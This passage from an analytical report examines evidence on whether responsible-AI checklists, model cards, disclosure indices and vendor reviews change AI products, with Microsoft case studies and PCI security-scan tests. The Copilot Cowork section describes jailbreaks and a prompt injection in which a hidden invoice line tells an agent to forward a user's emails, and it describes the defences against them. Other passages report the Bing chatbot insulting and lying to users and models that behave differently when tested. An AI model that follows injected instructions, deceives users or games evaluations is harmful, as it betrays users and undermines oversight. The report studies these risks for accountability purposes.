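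None of the experiments separately varied when people received guidance or whether they had to use it. In nearly all of them, people received it while they were working or minutes before they needed it. A customer may read AWS's lens in March and write the prompts in June, and nobody has tested how much of the effect would last that long. In one study, 10 of 11 people opened a datasheet while a researcher listened, but we can't infer from this how many would open one in their normal work.

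### Why effectiveness is seldom tested

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) helps explain why nobody has run a more convincing trial. In late 2022 the researchers identified 243 possible responsible AI tools, a category that includes checklists, and examined 37 publications about 27 of them. Most of the evaluations concerned usability. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether the tool changed how people developed AI or what they produced. Two of the four described trials of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. The researchers chose the 27 tools for variety, so these proportions may not hold for all tools.

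Part of the reason is that researchers who design software often feel they need a usability study to get published, and a small one is quick to run. An effectiveness study needs access to companies, which is hard to get, and both the tool and the team's way of working may change halfway through. Toolmakers are usually short of resources and often evaluate their own products. For aims such as fairness, they may also lack an agreed measure of success.

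Ease of use can conflict with effectiveness. Many tools are meant to interrupt the way people normally work, yet their designers try to fit them into existing routines and then judge them by how well they fit. Most evaluations also study one person at a time. Berman and colleagues point out that a practitioner may find a document easy to write during a study and then fail to persuade a manager to allow time for it at work. The experiments on harms share this weakness, because every participant worked alone, without a product manager pushing to launch.

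Berman and colleagues draw on education, where researchers also work in changing institutions and cannot control everything that affects the outcome. The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse to review evaluations of teaching methods against a common standard, but responsible AI has no equivalent.

A cloud vendor could run a better trial than most academics. It could offer its checklist and a trained adviser to a random half of new customers building one kind of application, such as a tool that writes property listings. It could then pay outsiders to test every finished product for the same defects. A third group given only the checklist would show whether the document helps without an adviser. The vendor would have to agree in advance to publish the result, because it would have little reason to publish a finding that its checklist made no difference.

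## What published documentation and code reveal

Developers publish documents and code that researchers can examine without interviewing anyone. Developers didn't produce this material for a study, so it reflects ordinary work better than an hour-long experiment does. Much of the research concerns model cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share AI models. Hugging Face offers a template for the cards, with sections such as training, evaluation, uses and limitations. How often developers fill in each section shows how far they use a vendor's document when it is encouraged but not required.

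### What developers fill in and leave out

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

To score the cards, the researchers wrote a program that looked for keywords in headings and text. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact. The table gives the share of cards with each section.

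| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A developer can copy the training settings into a card in minutes, whereas finding a model's limitations may take days of testing. The pattern therefore fits the theory that people follow the easy items on a voluntary list and skip the laborious ones. The sections that developers did fill in were often thin. Microsoft's fairness checklist asks for results broken down by group, but evaluation sections tended to give overall scores, which can hide errors that affect one group of people. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not for production use, and these may protect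 the developer more than they help the user.

The scoring method can give developers too much or too little credit. One vague sentence with the right keyword counts as much as a careful test report. The researchers also removed tables, code, links and images before the analysis. Developers often put test results in tables and discuss limitations in a linked paper, so the program may have missed some of this information.

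Liang and colleagues also found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after controlling for model type. They interpreted this as growing reluctance to discuss limitations. However, the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers who wrote short cards could have caused the fall even if established developers were as candid as before.

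### Adding cards to 42 models

In November 2022, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 fairly popular models whose existing cards were missing or had at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged nearly 600 words. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

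The team added the cards in two batches. In the batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is unconvincing because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the comparison models too.

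Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that cards make AI products safer. A good card might reduce downloads by showing people that a model does not suit their purpose. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model can gain a detailed card without any change to the model or any new thought by its developers. In 40 minutes, the employee could collect what was already known about a model but could hardly have tested it for bias.

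### Later audits

Cards have since become more common. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a census of about two million models on Hugging Face, 67% had a card. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters.

The documentation still has large gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 bills of materials that researchers generated for models on the site, using categories from OWASP, the security foundation. A bill of materials is a structured record of what a model contains and where it came from. The average record was 54% complete. Required fields and basic facts about the model were mostly present, but the part that draws on model cards was only 20% complete. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises a separate audit of 159,000 models, in which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave information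 about bias.

Smaller audits can check how thoroughly cards cover a topic as well as whether they cover it, but their results depend heavily on which cards they include. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated how thoroughly 100 cards covered each of several topics. More than 90% included evaluation metrics, whereas Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in only 15.4% of cards. Differences in the sample and in what counts as evaluation could explain much of this gap, so it is not good evidence of progress. More than 80% of the 100 cards did not address interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ten cards with ethics guidelines, drawing five at random from 22 cards that earlier studies had praised and five from those of the 30 most popular models at the time. This is a reasonable way to learn what good cards omit, but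 it cannot show what a typical card contains.

### What code can add

Code is more direct evidence of how a product was built than a card is. If a public project loads Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit, someone at least meant to use it, but they may have copied the line from an example, as most participants did when Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched practitioners work. Similarly, a line that sends text to OpenAI's free moderation service doesn't show whether the program blocks anything. That depends on the lines after it, so a researcher who counted only the first line couldn't tell a working filter from an ignored warning.

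Version histories are more useful because they date each change, which can help show whether a checklist led to it. *When Models Meet Users* cites a study of how developers maintain models on Hugging Face, which found that most maintenance concerned output data and metadata rather than code. As models aged, changes to their weights (the numbers learned in training) became less common relative to updates to documentation and configuration. This suggests that much documentation work happens once the model is largely fixed, when a question about its design can have little effect. Some improvements may not appear in these histories, though, because developers can release a corrected model under a new name.

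### Scores for disclosure

For large vendors, researchers can examine a wider range of publications. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for their own products. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from material the companies had published, and used an AI agent to search for anything the researchers had missed.

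Two members of the team scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They sent the results to the companies, whose corrections and additional disclosures helped raise the average score by nearly 10 points. The final average was 41, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. Companies that wrote their own reports tended to score considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute to those companies' effort.

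The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter, so the lower average that year does not necessarily mean that companies became much more secretive. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

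The scores for individual topics are more informative about vendor checklists than the averages. Companies earned 75% of the available points for helping customers reduce risks, a topic that includes guidance on responsible use and recommended defences against attacks. They earned only 29% for disclosing the model's impact, such as which products and large customers use it, and 25% for data on usage. Vendors thus publish advice much more readily than information that would help outsiders check whether customers follow it.

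Wan and colleagues measured how much companies disclose, not how responsibly they act. A company can earn a point by stating that it does not know how much energy its training used and naming the cloud provider that does. Companies may also have good reason to stay silent, since copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing even carefully chosen training data. The index also omits companies that decline to take part, unless the researchers assess them anyway. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia all declined, although Microsoft publishes its own transparency report.

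Some evidence suggests that the index itself changed what companies do. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal processes for preparing their reports. Unlike most vendor checklists, the index has outside scorers and a public ranking. But the changes were mainly in disclosure, and the number of companies that submitted reports fell from 14 to 7 the following year.

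### Promises to the White House

In 2023, before the Joint Commitment of September 2026, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76%, a lower rate than for the transparency index, partly because the promises were vague. The companies' scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

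Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps to market the model. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, because they built safety assessments into the process before launch and authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The trust and safety indicator is the closest to a release review, and 14 of the 16 companies published too little to satisfy it.

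A zero in this study may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights from theft, but companies have sensible reasons to keep their security measures private. High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies whose models produce no images or audio got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point on protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

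The study cannot show that the promises changed anything. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies signed that July and Apple signed a year later. Some companies may therefore have earned points for things they were already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did for each promise, so that outsiders can judge whether it made a difference.

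Scores for safety policies are even less direct evidence of what companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies on catastrophic risk using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores measure the quality of a company's commitments. To learn whether the company keeps them, someone would have to examine what happened when a model reached one of the policy's limits.

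### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD publishes reports in which companies and other organisations describe how they follow the code.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first 24 HAIP reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not how. The answers were mostly general and hard to verify. Organisations described programmes for attacking their own models but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, so a reader could credit a company with a release review that it had only decided to set up.

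The researchers also surveyed 110 people and interviewed others, and found that writing a report can help an organisation find gaps, clarify who is responsible for what and bring scattered policies together. These would be changes to how a company works, but the evidence for them comes from the survey and interviews, and the published reports do not show whether they happened.

The OECD revised the form in 2026, and several questions now have both tick boxes and space for an explanation. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) introduced the first 31 reports in the new format, which organisations submitted between June and September. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) then looked at AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or changing files. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these reported specific practices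 for identifying agents' risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. One very small company examined what each tool "could do without human action".

The explanations help readers distinguish a general assurance from a particular practice, but they do not show that anyone carried out the assessment well or changed an agent because of it. Participants also have commercial reasons to make a good impression. Goldman (2026), in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, made the business case for reporting on behalf of Salesforce, a software company that contributed to the new form. Such an advantage gives companies a reason to report, but also to leave out tests that went badly.

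The transparency index, the White House scores and the Hiroshima figures are based entirely on what companies disclosed about themselves. But for the index and the White House study, outsiders chose the criteria and judged the evidence. They could check some claims, such as whether anyone can download a model, but they could not watch a release meeting or rerun most of the tests. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM published enough for others to reproduce its risk evaluation.

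### Products that leave no public record

Most customers' products do not appear in any of these studies. The company behind the property website would not upload its listing application to Hugging Face, and no index would score it. Its records of error rates and thresholds would stay in its own files, so nobody searching public sources could tell whether the team had followed every item in the lens or never opened it.

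Smaller companies that do report may disclose little about the models they use. Bogen and colleagues found that some could not easily answer questions about data quality or risk reduction because suppliers or clients held the information. Gaps in their answers may reflect their place in the supply chain rather than a lack of care. The evidence from documents therefore mainly covers vendors and people who publish models, even though vendors write much of their guidance for customers.

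### Cards written by machines

Software was already writing parts of model cards before ChatGPT came out. Liang and colleagues found sections on environmental impact in 639 of 32,111 cards, and all but 97 of those sections matched the text that two automatic model-building tools produced. The 542 matching sections can be useful, because the tools track training emissions that a developer might otherwise never have calculated. But they show that the developer used a particular tool, not that anyone considered the environment.

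Language models can draft the rest of the card as well. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote cards from the material available about each AI model, with one source withheld at a time. Withholding the research paper left considerably more sections empty. How full a card was therefore depended a good deal on the source material, so a developer with a detailed paper could get a fuller card than one without, even if neither had given the card any thought.

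This weakens an already weak inference. When a person had to write every section, a full card at least showed that someone had spent time on it, perhaps the 40 minutes the Hugging Face employee needed. That person might have noticed a missing test while describing the results. A developer who accepts a machine's draft can skip this step, and the card may look better than one a careful engineer wrote in a hurry. Liang and colleagues listed ChatGPT among the resources for writing cards, as a way to brainstorm limitations. A language model used that way could help, as it did in the Farsight study.

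Before anyone had tested the property website's application, a language model could fill in the limitations section with a true statement such as "descriptions may occasionally mention features that a property does not have". It would be harder to honestly write "Three of 500 descriptions mentioned a feature that the flat lacked" without running the test. A model could also invent that figure, so a reader would still need the 500 listings and the results to check it.

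## Case reports from vendors and their customers

Some vendors publish summaries of internal records that outsiders cannot otherwise see. Microsoft is the best-documented vendor because it has published its internal rules, it reports on its reviews every year, and journalists have investigated some of its decisions.

### From impact assessment to release

Under the 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a team writes an impact assessment early, typically while defining the product. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team updates it at least once a year, whenever a new intended use is added, and before each new stage of release.

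The assessment also identifies "Sensitive Uses", which are products that could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The team must report these products to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which may add requirements.

The team then decides what the product must achieve before release and how to test it. For fairness, it sets a maximum performance gap between demographic groups and, where appropriate, a minimum level for every group. It tests a near-final version of the system to check that people can supervise it.

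A product that fails a test can still be released. If it misses its criteria for human oversight, the team must consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If the product works less well for one group, the team must reconsider the design, record any factors that justify the remaining difference, and tell customers about it. AWS's lens also lets teams document a problem instead of fixing it, but a customer using the lens can make that decision without consulting anyone.

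Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company compared the new version with more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The Standard now has one chapter for AI Microsoft develops and another for AI applications it buys from other companies to use. Requirements differ for models, platforms that customers build on, and finished applications. Core requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as when a product is an agent or holds long personal conversations with users. For products that hold such conversations, teams must discourage emotional entanglement and add safeguards for young people.

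Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software selects the requirements that apply. This should help with a common complaint in the interview studies that guidance was too general for real products. But a team that wrongly says its product takes no actions on a user's behalf could miss the rules for agents. Microsoft has added quality checks on this step but does not report how many errors they catch.

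The revision also puts more weight on what happens after launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that agents can keep memories, use tools and interact with other systems, so their risks may change once people start using them. The company therefore relies more on limiting which tools an agent can use and monitoring its actions.

### What a count of reviews measures

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten of the latter every working day. Agents accounted for about 30% of the cases in each group, and nearly 30% of the Sensitive Uses were systems Microsoft was building for a particular customer.

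Microsoft does not report how many of these products it altered, delayed or refused to release. It is also unclear how much scrutiny each one received, because the company variously describes the same 2,500 or so cases as submitted for expert guidance, reviewed and assessed.

The count of nearly 2,500 reviews measures activity, and it would be the same whether every review had removed a serious defect or none had changed anything. It can rise because a company launches more products, more teams obey the rule, or one product returns for several reviews. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and notes a rise in cases from teams that were replacing the model inside an existing product. The later total is almost twice as large, but that does not mean the reviews prevented twice as much harm.

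Training figures have the same weakness. In both reports, 99% of Microsoft's employees had completed the company's ethics course, which covers responsible AI. That figure has almost no room to rise, and it doesn't measure whether engineers did anything differently after the course.

The number of refusals would be more informative but still ambiguous. A company with no refusals might have reviewers who never say no, or teams that abandon bad ideas because they expect a refusal. It would help more to know what each product did before its review, what the reviewers asked for and what the team then changed. Microsoft publishes a few accounts that include some of this.

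### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that carries out tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. It went through a Sensitive Use review because it can act for the user.

The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified several risks. Users might "jailbreak" the agent, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. Attackers might hide instructions in material the agent reads, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. For instance, an emailed invoice could contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's recent messages to a stranger. The agent might also produce harmful content or carry out a task inaccurately.

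The product team tested for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork requires approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's first instructions already gave permission. It can reach only data the user can already open. It treats outside material with caution and warns the user about suspected hidden instructions. It labels its output as AI-assisted, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race.

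Crediting the review with these features requires knowing what the team would have built without it. The limit on data is the least likely to have come from the review, because Microsoft had already described the same limit as core to the design of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which includes Cowork. The team might also have included the approval step without the review, since few companies would buy an agent that emails their clients without asking. Microsoft's security work on other products already included defences against hidden instructions.

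The refusal to evaluate employees is a better candidate for a change caused by the checklist. Some managers would probably like the product to evaluate employees, so a team thinking only of sales might have let it. But Microsoft's lawyers could have asked for the refusal, since the EU AI Act treats software for evaluating workers as high-risk.

A dated design document from before the review would settle much of this, but Microsoft has not published one. Microsoft says the test results "showed a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but it gives no figures and does not say what the results were compared with. The approval rule also has a gap, because a user who writes "answer today's enquiries for me" may have given permission for a dozen emails that nobody will read before they go out.

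Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. The company collected feedback in between but does not list any changes that resulted.

### Cases with before-and-after evidence

Some of Microsoft's other cases give clearer evidence that testing changed a product. In Phi-4, one of its small language models, testers found that the model guessed sensitive facts about speakers, such as personality or country of origin, from their voices in 27% of test prompts. The rate fell to 0.4% when the team added a written instruction not to do this, so the cause of the change is fairly clear. But others can download the model, and developers who run it themselves decide whether to include the instruction.

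Testers of the image generator MAI-Image-1 noticed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. The team made the filter stricter to reduce the chance of worrying images, although it knew that the filter would also block some harmless ones. It accepted a trade-off that one would expect teams to avoid, given Hagendorff's argument about weak enforcement. However, child safety failures can carry severe legal penalties, so the case does not show that teams would accept similar trade-offs for fairness.

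Smart Impression drafts the summary section of radiology reports. After a Sensitive Use review, the team left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. During early testing, more than 100 radiologists used it on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later, public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with minor edits or none. Microsoft presents this as a success, and it may be one, but the acceptance rate does not measure accuracy. A busy radiologist can accept a draft that contains an error, and the rate would rise if radiologists came to trust the tool too much.

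### The withdrawal of emotion recognition

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers the functions of its Face service that inferred people's emotions, and attributes such as gender and age, from photographs. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft described the decision as part of bringing its products into line with the new version of the Standard, which it published at the same time.

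The Standard requires a team to show how well a model's output represents what it is supposed to represent. Emotion recognition does badly on this test because people smile when they are embarrassed as well as when they are happy. Microsoft acknowledged that experts do not agree on what an emotion is or on whether expressions mean the same thing across regions and demographic groups. It also feared that customers would use the inferences to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

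This is good evidence that the product changed, since any customer could confirm that the function had stopped working. It is weaker evidence that the Standard caused the change. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* that activists and academics had argued for years against selling such software. American and European legislators were debating limits on facial recognition, according to Fortune (2022). Tech Monitor noted that Google had already blocked its own cloud tool from reading some emotions the year before because the readings proved inaccurate.

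When Microsoft explained the decision, it included the problems with emotion recognition among the experiences that had shaped the Standard, so the same criticism may have produced both the rule and the withdrawal. The rule could still matter for later products, because Microsoft now examines any system that claims to infer emotions, whether from faces or anything else.

Despite the withdrawal, Microsoft kept the technology for Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people with visual impairments. A researcher quoted in the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* asked whether the company would also drop emotion sensing from its products for work, cars and education. Customers who wanted the feature could look for another supplier, so the effect on the public is unknown.

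Unlike a guide, Microsoft's decision to withdraw its emotion scores forced customers to change their products. Anyone whose product relied on the scores had to remove or replace them within a year, even if they had never read a document about responsible AI.

### A test without clearance

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft said in a statement for a 2023 British government summit that models including GPT-4 had been through this review.

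A *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, revealed that Microsoft had nevertheless tested GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board, learned of it informally after a board meeting. A Microsoft spokesperson at first denied to the *New York Times* that the tests had involved GPT-4. The company confirmed GPT-4's use only after the *New Yorker* published its findings.

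Fortune (2023) found a post from 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India reported that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had replied, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, and it is not certain which model produced the reply. But the exchange resembled what happened after Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot insulted users and lied to them, and Microsoft quickly restricted its responses, according to Business Today (2023). OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the launch.

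All this happened after Microsoft published the 2022 Standard, and the company did some of the work its rules called for. Chambers reported that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, recalled testers probing a new OpenAI model from the summer of 2022 to learn its abilities and limits. So a company can test a model seriously and still skip the step where someone else could stop its release. Nobody can know whether the board would have blocked the Indian test, or whether a review would have led to a better chatbot in February.

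The episode also shows that a vendor's own account may reveal little. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 had gone through review may be accurate for the general release, but a reader would not have guessed from it that people in India had used the model without clearance. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not at first disclose the test, although transparency is one of its responsible AI principles.

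OpenAI faced similar pressure before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, when its safety team expected to have very little time for testing. According to the Sun Journal, a company representative told reporters that leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. This was sensible, because managers can more easily accept a refusal when they have something else to launch. But the account comes from the company itself, and the fallback does not help with problems that a short test would miss.

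Reviewers can also do their work and still miss a problem. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault, searched more than 90 million security records, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### What makes customers act

Vendors cannot run release reviews for most products that customers build on their services, but they can do more than publish advice. The table shows what would happen to the property website if its operator ignored each of five measures.

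| Measure | If the property website ignores it |
|---|---|
| Optional guidance | Nothing happens |
| Filters on by default | The filters still block some harmful text |
| Access by application | The website cannot use the restricted service |
| Legal protection with conditions | The website may have to defend a copyright claim by itself |
| Usage terms with enforcement | The website may lose the service if the vendor finds out |

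Vendors offer a lot of optional help. By 2025, Microsoft had released 30 responsible AI tools with more than 155 features. Its 2026 report lists many more but does not include the number of customers who use them. In a survey that the research firm IDC conducted for Microsoft, more than 75% of respondents who used responsible AI tools said the tools had helped in areas such as privacy, customer experience and trust. These are the opinions of people who had already chosen to use the tools, and the survey did not test their products.

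Default filters depend less on customers' interest. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, screens text and images by default. Customers need Microsoft's approval for full control over the filters. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but developers have to add it to their programs themselves. A small team that never thinks about harmful content would therefore get some protection from Microsoft's filters but none from OpenAI's moderation service. General-purpose filters cover only broad harms, such as hate speech and violence, and would not flag a description that calls a flat ideal for "young professionals".

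EdChat, a chatbot for schools in South Australia, is one of the few examples of a customer using such filters. The state's education department wanted to protect students from harmful content, so it used Microsoft's filtering software and chose the settings itself. About 1,500 students and 150 teachers from eight secondary schools took part in the first eight-week trial. Microsoft reports that the filters let teachers concentrate on learning and that the trial gave the department confidence in the system. The company does not say how much harmful content the filters blocked or missed, or how often they blocked harmless questions. Because the department cared about safety from the start, it might have found another filter if Microsoft had not offered one.

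**Access by application** resembles a release review that the vendor imposes on its customers. Since June 2022, new customers have had to apply to use Microsoft's facial recognition and describe how they plan to use it. Existing customers had a year to get approval or lose access. Microsoft applies similar controls to a service that imitates a person's voice, which customers may not use to impersonate politicians in misleading ways. These rules can stop a product from being built, so their effect could be large. Measuring it would require the numbers of applications, refusals and customers who lost access, and some check on whether approved customers kept to the use they had described.

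Legal protection influences customers through their lawyers. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, which began in 2023, Microsoft agrees to defend customers against claims that the output of Copilot or the Azure OpenAI Service infringes copyright, provided they have put the required safeguards in place. An engineer who wants time to install a filter can therefore tell the finance director that the company could lose this protection without the filter. Practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review say this kind of argument persuades managers.

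Microsoft extended its copyright commitment to companies that resell its products after hearing from its partners, which suggests that businesses value it. But this does not show how many customers added a safeguard to qualify. The commitment also covers only copyright, so it does not help a buyer who travels to see a property because an AI-generated listing included a balcony that does not exist.

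Usage terms cover more kinds of harm, but a vendor can enforce them only if it discovers a breach. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services requires customers to arrange human oversight, and Anthropic's policy requires human review of certain decisions. A vendor can look for misuse in the requests that reach its models, but it usually cannot see whether anyone at the customer's company read the answer before acting on it. Vendors are therefore likely to be best at enforcing terms on conduct that their systems record, and worst at enforcing the careful working habits that most checklists recommend.

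Vendors enforce their terms in serious cases. Microsoft found that a criminal group had broken into customers' accounts with stolen credentials, altered what the AI services could do, and sold access to people who wanted to produce illicit content. The company cut off the group's access, went to court, seized a website and, in February 2025, named four of the developers. Because these people were intruders, the case is weak evidence of how Microsoft treats paying customers.

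A case from later in 2025 did involve a customer. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* and other outlets reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft was willing to enforce its terms against a government client, but it acted after press reports, and a small company that quietly skips human review is unlikely to attract that kind of coverage.

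Customers can also put pressure on vendors. Business users of Microsoft 365 Copilot who were worried about privacy asked for a way to turn off web searches without disabling other features, and Microsoft added the setting in November 2024. This account also comes from Microsoft, but it is specific, and the setting exists. Unlike most of the design changes in Cowork, this one has a clear cause, because Microsoft made it only after customers complained.

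### Turning written policy into tests

A newer approach turns written rules into tests that software can run. In June 2026 Microsoft released a free tool for this, ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing). A developer gives ASSERT a rule in ordinary language. The tool breaks it down into types of behaviour that the developer can inspect, generates test cases, runs them on the AI system, and scores the results against the original rule.

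The property website could start with the rule "Do not mention a feature unless the database lists it." ASSERT might divide violations of the rule into types, such as invented parking spaces, invented balconies and exaggerated views. It could then create records with blank fields, have the application describe each flat, and count the descriptions that fill the blanks with invented details. The team could rerun the tests whenever it changed the prompt or the vendor replaced the model.

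This addresses a weakness of paper checklists, where a team can answer a question once and never return to it. Customers can also run ASSERT continuously on a product in use. Because the tool keeps dated results and numbered versions of the tests, an auditor could repeat them instead of relying on the team's description. A related Microsoft tool, RAMPART, does something similar with attacks a red team has already found, so that old weaknesses do not return unnoticed.

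The quality of the tests depends on how precise the rule is. "Be fair to all buyers" doesn't define fairness, so the software may test for something easy to measure. The scoring can also be wrong. Microsoft's own researchers have found serious problems with the common practice of using one AI model to judge another's answers. In other work, they found that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

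A failed test also changes nothing if the team launches the product anyway. One Microsoft team, which runs a chatbot that helps customers choose products, halts deployment if the chatbot scores below a set standard on automated checks. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, also announced in June 2026, lets developers set fixed rules that apply while an agent is working, for example just before it uses a tool or returns an answer. The property website could use such a rule to hold back any description that mentions a balcony when the database lists none.

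So far, the only evidence about these tools is Microsoft's description of what they can do. The company has not reported how many customers run them, how many releases the tools have stopped or whether the products improved. Outsiders could find out some of this more easily if customers let them see ASSERT's stored results.

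## Evidence from security standards and checklists

Companies have used security checklists for much longer than responsible AI checklists, and researchers can check some of the results. They can plant a known flaw in a website to see whether an inspector finds it, or count the flaws that outsiders report in a program after its release. Such evidence about products is mostly missing for AI.

### Card payments

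The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. Visa, MasterCard and three other card companies formed a council to maintain it. The standard has 12 requirements, divided into 79 detailed items, on subjects such as network security, testing and staff.

According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), a shop needs to comply with the industry's security standard to keep its account with the bank that handles its card payments. The shop reports to that bank, and the bank reports to the card companies. The PCI Security Standards Council takes no part in enforcement, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*.

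Larger shops are checked more closely. Every shop answers a questionnaire about its own practices and must pass a remote security scan each quarter. Shops with more than six million card transactions a year also need a visit from an independent assessor, and those with between one and six million may need one. Most online shops are much smaller, so the bank relies on the scan and the owner's answers.

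To test the scans, Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scan could in principle find 29 of them, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before certification. They tested scanning services from six companies, four of them approved by the council. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanning company demanded, then asked for another scan.

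All six companies certified the shop while it still had flaws that should have disqualified it. Between 7 and 25 of the 29 detectable flaws remained. None of the scanners detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. They also missed both places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form, a well-known weakness called SQL injection.

Some companies found serious flaws and certified the shop anyway. All six detected that its database was open to the internet, but only two required a fix. The most thorough scanner raised a false alarm about SQL injection, so the researchers changed harmless code to clear the alarm, while the two real SQL injection flaws stayed in place.

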